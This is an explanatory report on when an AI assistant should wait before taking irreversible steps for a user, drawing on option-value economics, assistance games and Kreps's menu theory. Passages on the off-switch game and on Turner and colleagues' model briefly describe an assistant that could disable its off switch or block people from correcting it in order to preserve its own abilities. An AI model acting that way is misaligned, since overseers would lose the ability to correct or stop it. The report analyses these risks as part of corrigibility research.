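# The assistant's uncertainty about a user versus the user's uncertainty about themselves

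## Irreversible choices, waiting to learn, and who is uncertain

An AI assistant acts for a person by searching, buying, booking travel, and drafting and sending messages. To do this well, it needs some idea of what the person wants, which requests seldom spell out. The user may have a clear preference but not have mentioned it. They may not have worked out what they want. Or their values may still be forming, so that nobody could state them yet. When the next step can't be undone, any of these might be a reason for the assistant to wait and keep the user's options open. Researchers in AI, economics and philosophy differ on which of them are reasons to wait, and on what kind of reason each would be.

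Most of the vocabulary comes from two bodies of work. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out the value of postponing an irreversible choice. In the 2010s, computer scientists built a formal model of a helper that does not know the goal of the person it helps.

### Irreversible choices and the value of information

In economics, a decision is irreversible when it commits resources, or brings costs, that nobody can later recover. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on environmental cost-benefit analysis, uses forest clearing as its main example and treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, since another forest may grow on the cleared land but will not be the same one.

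Fisher (2000) recalled in *Reflections on Irreversibility* that fellow economists at first resisted the idea when he and John Krutilla presented it in the 1970s. Some replied that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards. Others replied that nothing is, because enough money and technique will repair any loss or supply a substitute. Fisher answered that the distinction is still useful, because taking down a dam does not bring back the canyon, and a good copy is no substitute for someone who cares about the original. He also pointed out that irreversibility affects how the options compare, but an irreversible decision may still be the right one. His canyon example raises a difficulty for an assistant, because how irreversible a step is depends partly on what the person cares about, which may itself be uncertain.

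The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision maker learns something before taking it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the notion to an assistant whose user has asked for a flight to London without mentioning budget, departure time or stopovers. For each question it might put to the user, the assistant works out

value of the question = (expected result of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (expected result of the best action now).

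The assistant asks a question if the question's value exceeds the trouble it causes the user. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions the theorem needs. One is that the agent's actions must not change how likely the possible facts are. An assistant that influences what its user comes to want would violate this condition.

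### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the central idea about postponement in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and Michael Hanemann later simplified it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets it out in two periods. In period one, a decision maker either goes ahead with a project (1) or leaves things as they are (0). Going ahead is final, but waiting keeps both choices open in period two. A fact θ that affects the project's value is unknown in period one and becomes known before period two.

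Traeger then distinguishes three ways of valuing the decision to leave things alone for now:

- Vˡ(0), where l stands for learning, is the value of postponing when the decision maker will know θ before choosing again. For each possible θ they take the better course, and the value is the average over all of these.
- Vᵖ(0), where p stands for postponing, is the value when the choice stays open but no news arrives. The decision maker has to pick the one course that is better on average.
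- Vⁿ(0), where n stands for never, is the value when the project is now or never and they turn it down.

Going ahead at once has the same value, V(1), in all three settings, because it leaves nothing to decide later. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who has postponed:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0).

It can be zero but never negative, since a person who chooses after seeing the facts can always do what they would have done without seeing them. Traeger gives the name simple option value to what postponement is worth without any learning, merely because the project is still available next period:

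SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0).

The net present value, NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), is the ordinary cost-benefit figure, the gain from going ahead now compared with never doing so. The decision rule is to postpone if

QOV + SOV > NPV

and to go ahead if the inequality runs the other way. The derivation takes one line. QOV and SOV add up to Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), and subtracting NPV leaves Vˡ(0) − V(1), which is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of acting now.

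In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Its net present value is 1, so a conventional analysis would approve it. Delaying it by one period multiplies the cost and payoff by a discount factor β, which is below 1. Without learning, the delayed project is worth β, so there is no reason to delay. With learning, the decision maker pays the cost only if the project will succeed, which adds β/2. Delay is then better whenever β is above two thirds.

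This reasoning supports waiting only if the outcome is uncertain, the step can't be reversed, and more will be learned before the postponed choice. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, so uncertainty alone is never a sufficient reason to wait, however high the stakes.

The theory does not imply that the quasi-option value will be large. The same chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a wild relative of maize grows that might yield a perennial crop. Although the expected future benefits were much higher from developing the land ($3.111 billion) than from preserving it ($0.763 billion),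 the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. Developing immediately would be justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

Fisher and Hanemann flag as very important the assumption that what people learn by period two does not depend on what they do in period one. This is reasonable for the wild maize, because people learn the plant's worth by researching it, not by clearing its habitat. It is much less obvious for someone who finds out whether they like something only by trying it.

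### A hotel for Alice

For example, Alice has asked her assistant to arrange a hotel for a trip. The assistant can book now at a non-refundable rate, or hold a free reservation at the normal rate and confirm or cancel it later. The benefit of the stay to Alice, after paying the normal rate, is equally likely to be any figure between −40 and 60. A negative figure means the stay is worth less to her than it costs. The non-refundable rate saves her 5.

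| What the assistant does | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Books the non-refundable rate now | 15 |
| Holds the reservation, and her benefit becomes known before the deadline | 18 |
| Holds the reservation, and nothing more becomes known | 10 |
| Makes no booking, now or later | 0 |

Booking immediately is worth 15 on average, which is the average benefit of 10 plus the saving of 5. If she reserves instead and the benefit becomes known in time, she cancels whenever it is negative. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is positive, in which case it averages 30, so reserving is worth 18 on average. If nothing becomes known, she confirms the reservation anyway, since 10 is better than 0, and has gained nothing by giving up the saving.

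The quasi-option value is 18 − 10 = 8, the simple option value is 10 − 0 = 10, and the net present value is 15 − 0 = 15. Since 8 + 10 is more than 15, the assistant should hold. Equivalently, waiting costs Alice the discount of 5 but gains her 8 from learning. If the hotel raised the discount above 8, the assistant should book.

The case for holding the room disappears if any of the three conditions is missing. If everyone already knew that the stay would bring Alice a benefit of 30, the assistant should book at once and collect the 5. If instead the cheap rate were refundable, the assistant should book it and let Alice cancel if she needs to, which is worth about 21. If the booking were only partly irreversible because the cheap rate carried a cancellation fee, booking would still be better than holding as long as the fee was below about 10.5. If Alice's benefit becomes known before the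 deadline with probability p, holding is worth 10 + 8p, which exceeds 15 only when p is more than five eighths. At even odds holding is worth 14, so the chance that she finds out is too low to justify it.

Holding with learning beats the best Alice could do without learning by only 3, since without learning the assistant would have booked at once for 15. Fisher and Hanemann describe the quasi-option value, here 8, as the value of information conditional on not having acted yet, and show that it is always at least as large as the unconditional value, here 3. The OECD chapter prefers to use the name quasi-option value for the overall gain from waiting, which for Alice would be 3. From here on, this report uses Traeger's definition, which gives 8. Some of these relations need adjusting when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much land to develop, according to the abstract of *Information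 and the concept of option value* (1989). Alice's booking is all or nothing, so they need no adjustment here.

### Assistance games

The hotel calculations don't require an assistant, since Alice could have done them herself. The standard two-party model is the assistance game, in which a human and an AI act in the same environment and share a payoff that depends on something the human knows and the AI has to infer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace this model to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. In their notation, both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the environment, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ is the human's goal. Only the human sees θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it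 watches the human.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a particular house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the person knocks out one block, the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. With a simulated builder, the trained assistant cut the builder's actions from about 200 to 158 per house, and the two finished slightly more of the house.

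This appeals to AI safety researchers because the assistant succeeds only by advancing the user's real goal, not by pleasing the user or pursuing its own guess, so it has a reason to find out what that goal is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the goal can also give the assistant a reason to let a person switch it off, because the decision to do so is evidence about what the person wants.

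*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the assistance game as one in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the model by letting the preference change from one round to the next, but in each round the human still acts on a preference that they can see and the assistant cannot. In the basic game, Alice therefore knows precisely what the hotel stay is worth to her, and the whole range from −40 to 60 reflects the assistant's uncertainty.

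### Three ways of not knowing

Traeger's model, by contrast, treats θ as unknown and then known, without distinguishing one person's ignorance from another's. The spread from −40 to 60 could describe at least three situations, and the table above would be the same in all of them.

Alice may know what she wants while the assistant does not. Perhaps she has meant to visit the town for years, or perhaps she agreed to the trip out of politeness and hopes it will be cancelled. Assistance games describe this case, in which only the assistant is uncertain.

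Alice may not know either, although there is or will be an answer. In March, she may not know whether she will want company or rest in June. Economists have long allowed for this kind of uncertainty. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, let a person's utility function depend on how events turn out, so that the person "is not certain what his preferences will be" until they know which event has occurred. They call this demand uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about what will be available. Cyert and DeGroot went further in the 1970s and, as London and Mohseni describe it, treated a person's values as an unknown quantity that the person estimates from experience, much as a statistician would.

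London and Mohseni study what people learn about their values by thinking. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Both already cared about these things but had not distinguished between them. They separate this kind of learning from experiences that change what a person prefers.

Finally, there may be nothing to know yet. Whether Alice becomes someone who loves walking holidays may depend on whether she goes on one, whom she meets there and what she makes of it afterwards. If so, her values on the matter are unformed, and no fact about her today settles the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes it as an axiom that people construct preferences through interaction, and cites John Dewey's view that goals emerge through action and shift with its results. If that is right, θ is a poor symbol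 for what Alice lacks. One can still put probabilities on what she will come to value, but her own choices, and perhaps her assistant's, will help bring about the outcome being forecast.

Self-uncertainty is hard to distinguish from unformed values in practice. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people shop for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, one at a time. Participants could state a preference or ask for help, and every one of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. This is good evidence that people often cannot answer a direct question about what they want, though the sample is small and the stakes were imaginary. It does not show whether the examples uncovered a liking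 or produced one, because someone who sees a roll neck and chooses it would behave the same way in either case.

Saracay and colleagues describe users as constructing their preferences, but their formal model gives each user a target item from the start. The right value for every feature is the one that item has, and the user discovers these values gradually. In the terms used here, that is self-uncertainty. The same is largely true of *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents that separates preferences a user holds but has not stated from "triggered" preferences, which form only when the agent brings up something relevant. For example, a runner may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them. All five models tested did worst on triggered preferences and on preferences that no available option could satisfy, so the distinction matters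 in practice. But the users were language models working from a script that already contained the triggered preference, with an instruction not to mention it until the subject came up. A preference that does not exist yet is hard to benchmark because the designers need a correct answer to score against.

Views differ on which condition gives an assistant a reason to keep a user's options open: the assistant not knowing what the user wants, the user not knowing, or the user's values not having formed yet. On one view, the assistant's ignorance is enough, because an assistant that might be wrong about the user does better to leave the decision to someone who knows. A rival view holds that the assistant and the user can pool what they know by talking, so a reason to wait remains only where the user also expects to learn something about their own future preferences. Some philosophers hold that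 unformed values give a different reason, which is to leave people room to become who they will be, and that this reason would stand even if waiting brought no information.

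## The view that the assistant's ignorance is reason enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that a machine should be unsure of its own objective. Machines are usually built to pursue a goal that people have written down, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he points out that people seldom write down their goals completely or correctly. He proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Such an assistant has a reason to be careful with Alice's money and time simply because it may be wrong about what she wants, even if she is perfectly clear about it herself.

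### The off-switch game

The main formal result behind this view comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and concerns whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but it has only a probability distribution over U. The human may be unable to write down her preferences, but she chooses according to them.

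Suppose that she is rational, and so allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The theorem states that waiting is then never worse than the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, by the amount

Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

Here E stands for an average and P for a probability. By waiting, the robot avoids both the loss of good from switching itself off (the expression before the "and") and the harm from always going ahead (the expression after it).

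The example of Alice's hotel, without the discount, comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells it. Booking the hotel outright is worth 10 on average, as before. Proposing it and letting her decide is worth 18, since she accepts only if she would like the stay. The two quantities in the formula are 18 and 8, and the advantage of deferring is the smaller one, 8.

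Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never hurts. The assistant learns from Alice's yes or no whether U is positive, so the result depends on the link between her decision and her preferences. If the assistant were switched off at random, for example by lightning, waiting could never beat the better of acting and stopping.

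The assistant gains less from deferring as it becomes more confident that the action is good or that it is bad. In another of Neth's examples, the assistant believes that the stay is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. Booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. If the assistant were certain that she wanted the stay, deferring would gain nothing, and would be worse than booking if there were any chance of Alice choosing wrongly. This is the best evidence for the view that the assistant's ignorance is the reason to defer, because that reason weakens as the assistant becomes more certain.

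People do choose wrongly, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. To allow for error, they let the human make occasional mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and give the robot a normally distributed belief about U with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

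Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value to her. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were unrelated to U. The other term is what it expects to gain because they depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The human may choose badly in this version, but she still knows U by definition.

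Designers can make an assistant more deferential by making it less sure of itself, but this can also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, giving the robot more uncertainty than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

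### Consulting someone who knows

In the off-switch game, the human already knows U, so the robot gains by consulting her without waiting for anything to happen later. This gain differs from the value of keeping an option open over time, although both equal 8 in the hotel example.

The difference appears once the discount of 5 is restored. Suppose Alice knows what the stay is worth to her and answers messages at once. The assistant can ask her and book the non-refundable rate if she says yes. She will say yes if the stay is worth more than −5 to her at the normal rate, because the discount offsets a loss of up to 5. The chance of that is 65 per cent, and she then gains 32.5 on average, so asking is worth about 21. Holding the reservation until she makes up her mind is worth 18, and booking without asking is worth 15. The best course is therefore to ask Alice and then make the irreversible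 choice immediately, so the assistant's ignorance is a reason to consult her but not to keep the reservation open.

Deferring also gains nothing over booking if Alice is as ignorant as the assistant. The stay is worth 10 to her on average, so she will accept.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. This possibility is related to what critics call the problem of fully updated deference.

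### Plans that wait for an answer

The argument for keeping options open is stronger when the person knows what she wants but can't say so yet. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave an example on the podcast TalkRL while discussing *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper he wrote with Russell and others. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

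Shah contrasts this with reward learning, in which one part of a system estimates what people want and another part acts on the estimate. The estimate may include uncertainty, but the part that acts cannot plan to learn more. With Alice away, it would have to pick a filling. An assistant in Shah's sense learns and acts together, so it can plan around an answer it does not have yet. It also asks only the questions its plans require, whereas a reward learner might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, because that is a fact about her preferences. An assistant can also learn during a task and act on what it learns, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients. If all the questions must come before any action, the two approaches are equivalent.

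The pie example is a real case of an assistant keeping options open solely because of its own ignorance. Alice may have wanted cherry since breakfast, and the robot is still right to leave the filling undecided until evening. But it waits because it can't reach her. If she answered her phone, it could add the cherries at once, and if she weren't coming home before dinner, it should choose the most likely filling. The reward learner could be just as uncertain as the assistant and still gain nothing from leaving the filling open, so ignorance is a reason to wait only when the system can learn something and use it. Shah adds that the argument shows what an ideal assistant would do, but not how to build one.

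### The delayed specification game

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a general model of this kind of waiting. They wanted to explain why an AI should avoid side effects, such as breaking furniture while crossing a room. In their delayed specification game, the human knows the true objective from the start but reveals it to the assistant only at a random later time. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about the objective, and its actions don't affect when the human reveals it. Their examples include a driver who waits between fares where they could reach many likely passengers, and a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before anyone has sat down.

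Suppose the human has a chance p of revealing the objective at each step. Let R̄(s) be the immediate reward in world state s, averaged over all the possible objectives. Let V̄(s) be the total reward the assistant could go on to earn from s if it knew the objective, averaged the same way. V̄ is high in states from which the assistant could serve many different objectives well.

With probability p the news comes, and the assistant can expect V̄(s). With probability 1 − p it does not, and the assistant collects R̄(s) and carries on in ignorance. It should therefore score each state as

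(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s),

and discount later steps by an extra factor of 1 − p, because it may have heard by then. Dividing the score by 1 − p does not change which policy is best, and gives

R̄(s) + [p / (1 − p)] × V̄(s).

The weight on staying able to serve many objectives is thus p/(1 − p), the odds of hearing in any one step. It is 1 when p is a half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1, since an assistant that will hear at the next step should care only about being well placed when it does. As p approaches 0, the weight approaches 0, and the assistant should simply do what is best on average. Turner and colleagues wrongly give this last limit as infinity, and infer that an assistant becomes more cautious when it expects correction to come later. Their formula implies the opposite, as does their remark elsewhere in the paper that the assistant can do no better than maximise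 average reward as the expected time of correction approaches infinity.

A small weight can still matter if a long future follows the news. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.996, which makes one extra unit of reward in every later step worth 250 units. With p at 1 per cent, the weight is about 0.01, so keeping the ability to earn that extra unit is worth giving up about 2.5 units of average reward in each step of waiting.

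Alice's hotel has a deadline, so what matters is the chance that she answers in time. As in the first section, holding the reservation is worth 10 + 8p, where p is now that chance, and it beats booking, which is worth 15, only if p is above 0.625. Suppose she knows what she wants but is trekking somewhere with poor reception, and has a 20 per cent chance of replying on any given day. The chance of a reply is 59 per cent within four days, which is too low, and 67 per cent within five, which is enough. If the deadline is a week away, holding is worthwhile as long as the daily chance is above about 13 per cent. The threshold for p also depends on the discount lost by waiting. If the discount were 1 instead of 5, holding would break even at a one-in-eight chance of a reply before the deadline.

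Turner and colleagues tested their criterion in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner; in the other, it can bump into a passing person. They compared an ordinary agent with a cautious one, which is penalized for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals, and scored each as if it learned the true objective after ten steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, the cautious agent did better 780 times in the crate world but only 493 times in the other, and they were unsure why the results differed. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the cautious agent scored 472 points more than the ordinary one in one world and 495 more in the other. When the true objective was the exact reverse, it scored only 2 and 20 points less. This is good evidence that caution can leave an agent able to achieve very different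 objectives, at least in worlds this small. But Turner and colleagues did not derive this form of caution from their model.

The model also protects the assistant's abilities, which are not necessarily the user's options. This distinction doesn't matter in the hotel example, because Alice acts through the assistant. But if the assistant moved her savings into an account that only it could operate, it could still serve any wish she later revealed, while she could no longer use the money without it. Turner and colleagues note that an assistant seeking to keep its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it. Their model rules this out by assuming that the assistant can't affect whether or when the human reveals the objective.

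### Widening the user's choices

Russell claims that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions available to the human. He gives no derivation, and another of his remarks suggests that the claim needs a further condition. He notes that if nobody can resolve an uncertainty about the objective, it averages out, and the machine may as well treat the average as its objective. Ignorance alone therefore can't be enough, and there must also be some source of knowledge about the human's preferences.

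The assistant could learn the objective from a later message. In the delayed specification game, an assistant that expects the same average reward from every state should act only to preserve its ability to serve whatever objective it is given. This supports something close to Russell's claim, but about the assistant's own abilities.

Alice can also use her knowledge by choosing, without telling the assistant anything. If the assistant reserves one room for her, worth between −40 and 60 as before, and she takes it or leaves it, the reservation is worth 18. If it reserves rooms at two hotels, equally uncertain and independent, and she takes the better one or neither, the arrangement is worth 28.8. The assistant therefore has a good reason to widen her choice, even though it knows no more about her than before.

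Russell's claim therefore holds up well if the user knows what she wants by the time she chooses and the extra options are cheap. If she can't tell which hotel she would prefer, or whether she would like either, the second reservation adds nothing, and both arrangements are worth 10.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose assistants that increase a person's control over their surroundings when the person's goal is hard to infer. They add human empowerment to the training objective, so their work leaves open whether an assistant would widen people's choices merely because it did not know their goals.

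### The informed human in recent models

Recent work has made assistance games much larger and better understood, but the human in them still usually knows the payoff. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the human player can see the plan of the house from the start. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help with some tasks, such as digging the foundations, but a great deal to help with the final decorations, much like Shah's crust and filling. A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Its inaction didn't help the player, though it could easily be mistaken for caution. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, trains the assistant to predict rewards and the human's actions and to plan with those predictions. Their assistant built about 27 per cent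 of the house and reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The game is a weak test of keeping options open, though, because removing a misplaced block restores the lost point.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a model in which the human's preferences vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Alice might want a quiet hotel in one round and a lively one in the next, but nothing the assistant booked could have caused the change. The paper also proves that learning to assist faces fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Each round's payoff depends only on that round's preference and actions, so no choice in one round rules out a choice in another. When preferences are fixed in advance, the human and the assistant can learn to achieve about 63 per cent of the payoff from the best fixed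 pair of strategies, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee more. This is a substantial result about communication, but it does not bear on when to postpone an irreversible step, because the model has no irreversible steps.

Researchers can drop the simplifying assumption that the human fully knows their own preferences. Russell lists humans who don't know their own preferences as a possible extension, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models people who are still learning what they want. But such a model includes the user's uncertainty as well as the assistant's, so its results can't be attributed to the assistant's ignorance alone.

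*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The Minecraft assistant can assign probability to a vast number of possible houses, but it assigns none to the possibility that the builder has no particular house in mind.

### When the answer may mislead

Neth accepts the hotel calculation but denies that it guarantees deference. One of his objections is that an assistant may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when exact ones would be guesswork. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid free information, partly because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also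 computationally intractable, so a real assistant will at best approximate it. An agent that doubts its own updating can have reason to refuse information.

This shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Designers who cared most about deference could also leave out the decision rules that lead an agent to avoid information. Neth replies that this would be a real drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and might want an assistant that shares their attitude.

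Neth's objection about misleading answers is more serious. The assistant may mishear Alice, or she may lie or deceive herself. Neth returns to the assistant that is 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel, and supposes that her answer is wrong with probability ε. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the assistant could hear her answer and still decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, but at an error rate of 2 per cent it would book the hotel regardless of her answer.

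The original hotel is much less fragile. There, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so the assistant should defer unless more than about 31 per cent of Alice's answers are wrong. In general, let G be the expected gain from the cases where she would like the stay and L the expected loss from those where she would not. If booking is the assistant's best guess, deferring is better as long as

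ε < L / (G + L).

Neth's threshold is so low because the assistant is confident and because Alice can lose at most 10 from the stay. If the chance of a bad outcome were still one in ten but the average loss were 200 instead of 5, the assistant should tolerate an error rate of up to 33 per cent. In another of Neth's examples, which he takes from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that recognised how bad this might be would have a strong reason to ask first, even if the answers were unreliable.

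However, the assistant has to recognise the danger. If it is wrongly confident that people won't mind an orange sky, it will see little to gain from asking and will treat their objections as mistakes. Neth argues that giving a machine the right initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as giving it the right objective, which is the problem uncertainty was supposed to remove. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly concede this when they warn about overconfidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* mentions, as a partial safeguard, that a robot would typically lose confidence and not act if it saw a person do something very unlikely under all of its hypotheses. That would not help if one of those hypotheses was that people often say no by mistake.

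Better microphones would deal with mishearing, and an assistant that Alice trusted might give her less reason to lie. Self-deception is harder to fix, because her answer would be sincere but wrong. If her answers were no better than a coin toss, deferring to her over the original hotel would be worth 5, half as much as booking it without asking. The assistant would be just as ignorant of her preferences as before, but asking her would no longer be a good way to learn them.

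## The view that the user's uncertainty about their own future preferences is the source

If Alice can't yet tell whether she will enjoy staying at the hotel, asking her won't help, but waiting might if she will be able to tell later. Economists have studied this reason for waiting mostly in models of one person deciding alone, with no helper who might not know what that person wants.

### Kreps's theorem

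The economist David Kreps studied people who first choose among sets of options, which economists call menus, and later pick one option from the menu they chose. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* explains his idea with a dinner several months away, where choosing a restaurant is choosing a menu and ordering comes later. Someone who knew what they would want that night would value each restaurant by its best dish. If they were going to want steak, a restaurant that served steak and salad would be worth no more to them than one that served only steak. So someone who strictly prefers having both dishes available to having either one alone seems to be unsure which they will want.

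Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this into a general result. He assumed that a person's ranking of menus meets three conditions:

- The person can rank all the menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't improve that one either.

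The last condition is reasonable for anyone who values an option only because they might choose it. If Alice sees no point in having a city hotel as an alternative to a mountain hotel, because she can't imagine ever preferring the city, she should also see no point in adding it to a choice between mountains and sea.

Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it agrees with a formula of the form

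V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max u_s(x), with the maximum taken over the options x in menu A.

Here s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is what option x is worth to someone with that taste. The person values a menu as if they will learn their taste and then choose the best option for it. The menu's value is the average worth of that best option across all possible tastes, weighted by their probabilities.

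Suppose Alice is equally likely to want mountains or sea in June. A hotel in the place she wants is worth 10 to her, and a hotel in the other place is worth 0. A menu with only one of the hotels is worth 5 on average. A menu with both is worth 10, because she can choose after she learns which she wants. If she had to choose before then, the menu with both would be worth only 5. The difference of 5 is a quasi-option value in Traeger's sense, and it comes entirely from what Alice will learn about herself.

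### Recovering tastes and beliefs from choices

Kreps derived people's lists of possible tastes from their choices, without assuming that they had such lists in mind, but more than one list may fit the same choices. An example from Dekel and colleagues can be applied to Alice's trip. She is considering mountains, sea and city, and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Two different lists of tastes would give the same ranking of menus. In the first, each of three possible tastes favours one destination and makes her indifferent between the other two. In the second, the three tastes never leave her indifferent: mountains over city over sea, sea over mountains over city, and city over sea over mountains.

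Dekel and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding gambles to the menu. Suppose Alice can have either the mountains or a coin toss between sea and city, and someone offers to add a coin toss between mountains and sea. If her tastes are of the kind with one favourite, the addition is worthless, and the value of the menu, summed over the three tastes, stays at 5. If her tastes are of the other kind, the value rises from 4.5 to 5, because she would take the new gamble whenever she ranked sea first and city last. We can therefore tell which account is right from the price she would pay for the addition. They proved that such evidence in effect determines the whole list of possible tastes, as long as each taste ranks gambles by expected utility. The main requirement is that people place no value on being allowed to toss a coin between options they already have. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later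 corrected the axioms behind two of the three versions of the result.

This makes it possible to compare how unsure people are. If Bob values every added option that Alice values, and some others, then Bob's list of possible tastes includes every taste that leads Alice to want flexibility.

Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a longer menu is never worse. Someone who fears temptation may prefer a kitchen with only healthy snacks to one that also has sweets. Their theorem separates the tastes for which a person wants flexibility from those for which they want commitment. An assistant that treats all uncertainty about future tastes as a request for more options would wrongly add options where the person wants commitment.

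Even from a complete list of tastes, an assistant cannot tell how likely each one is. In Alice's case, a taste with a probability of one half and a value of 10 adds 5 to the value of a menu, and so does a taste with a probability of one quarter and a value of 20. She would therefore choose the same menus if she thought a taste for mountains unlikely (one quarter) but strong (20), and a taste for the sea likely (three quarters) but weak (6⅔). An assistant deciding only which hotels to keep today would not need to know which account was true. But if news made the taste for mountains certain, keeping the mountain hotel would be worth 10 on one account and 20 on the other.

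Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, separates the two by using public information that changes the odds of each taste but not its strength. In his example, a retailer will face high or low demand for a product. The chance of high demand is two thirds if consumer confidence turns out high and one third if it turns out low. The retailer ranks contracts that give different amounts of flexibility in the two cases. Suppose that an observer tries to explain the same ranking with other beliefs, multiplying the probability of high demand by r_h and of low demand by r_l, and adjusting the utilities to compensate. The probabilities must still add up to 1 in both cases, so

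⅔r_h + ⅓r_l = 1 and ⅓r_h + ⅔r_l = 1.

The only solution is r_h = r_l = 1, so the original beliefs were the only ones possible. If consumer confidence were unrelated to demand, the two equations would be the same and the beliefs would remain unknown. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, by Krishna and Sadowski, extends Kreps's approach to recurring decisions, such as how much to save.

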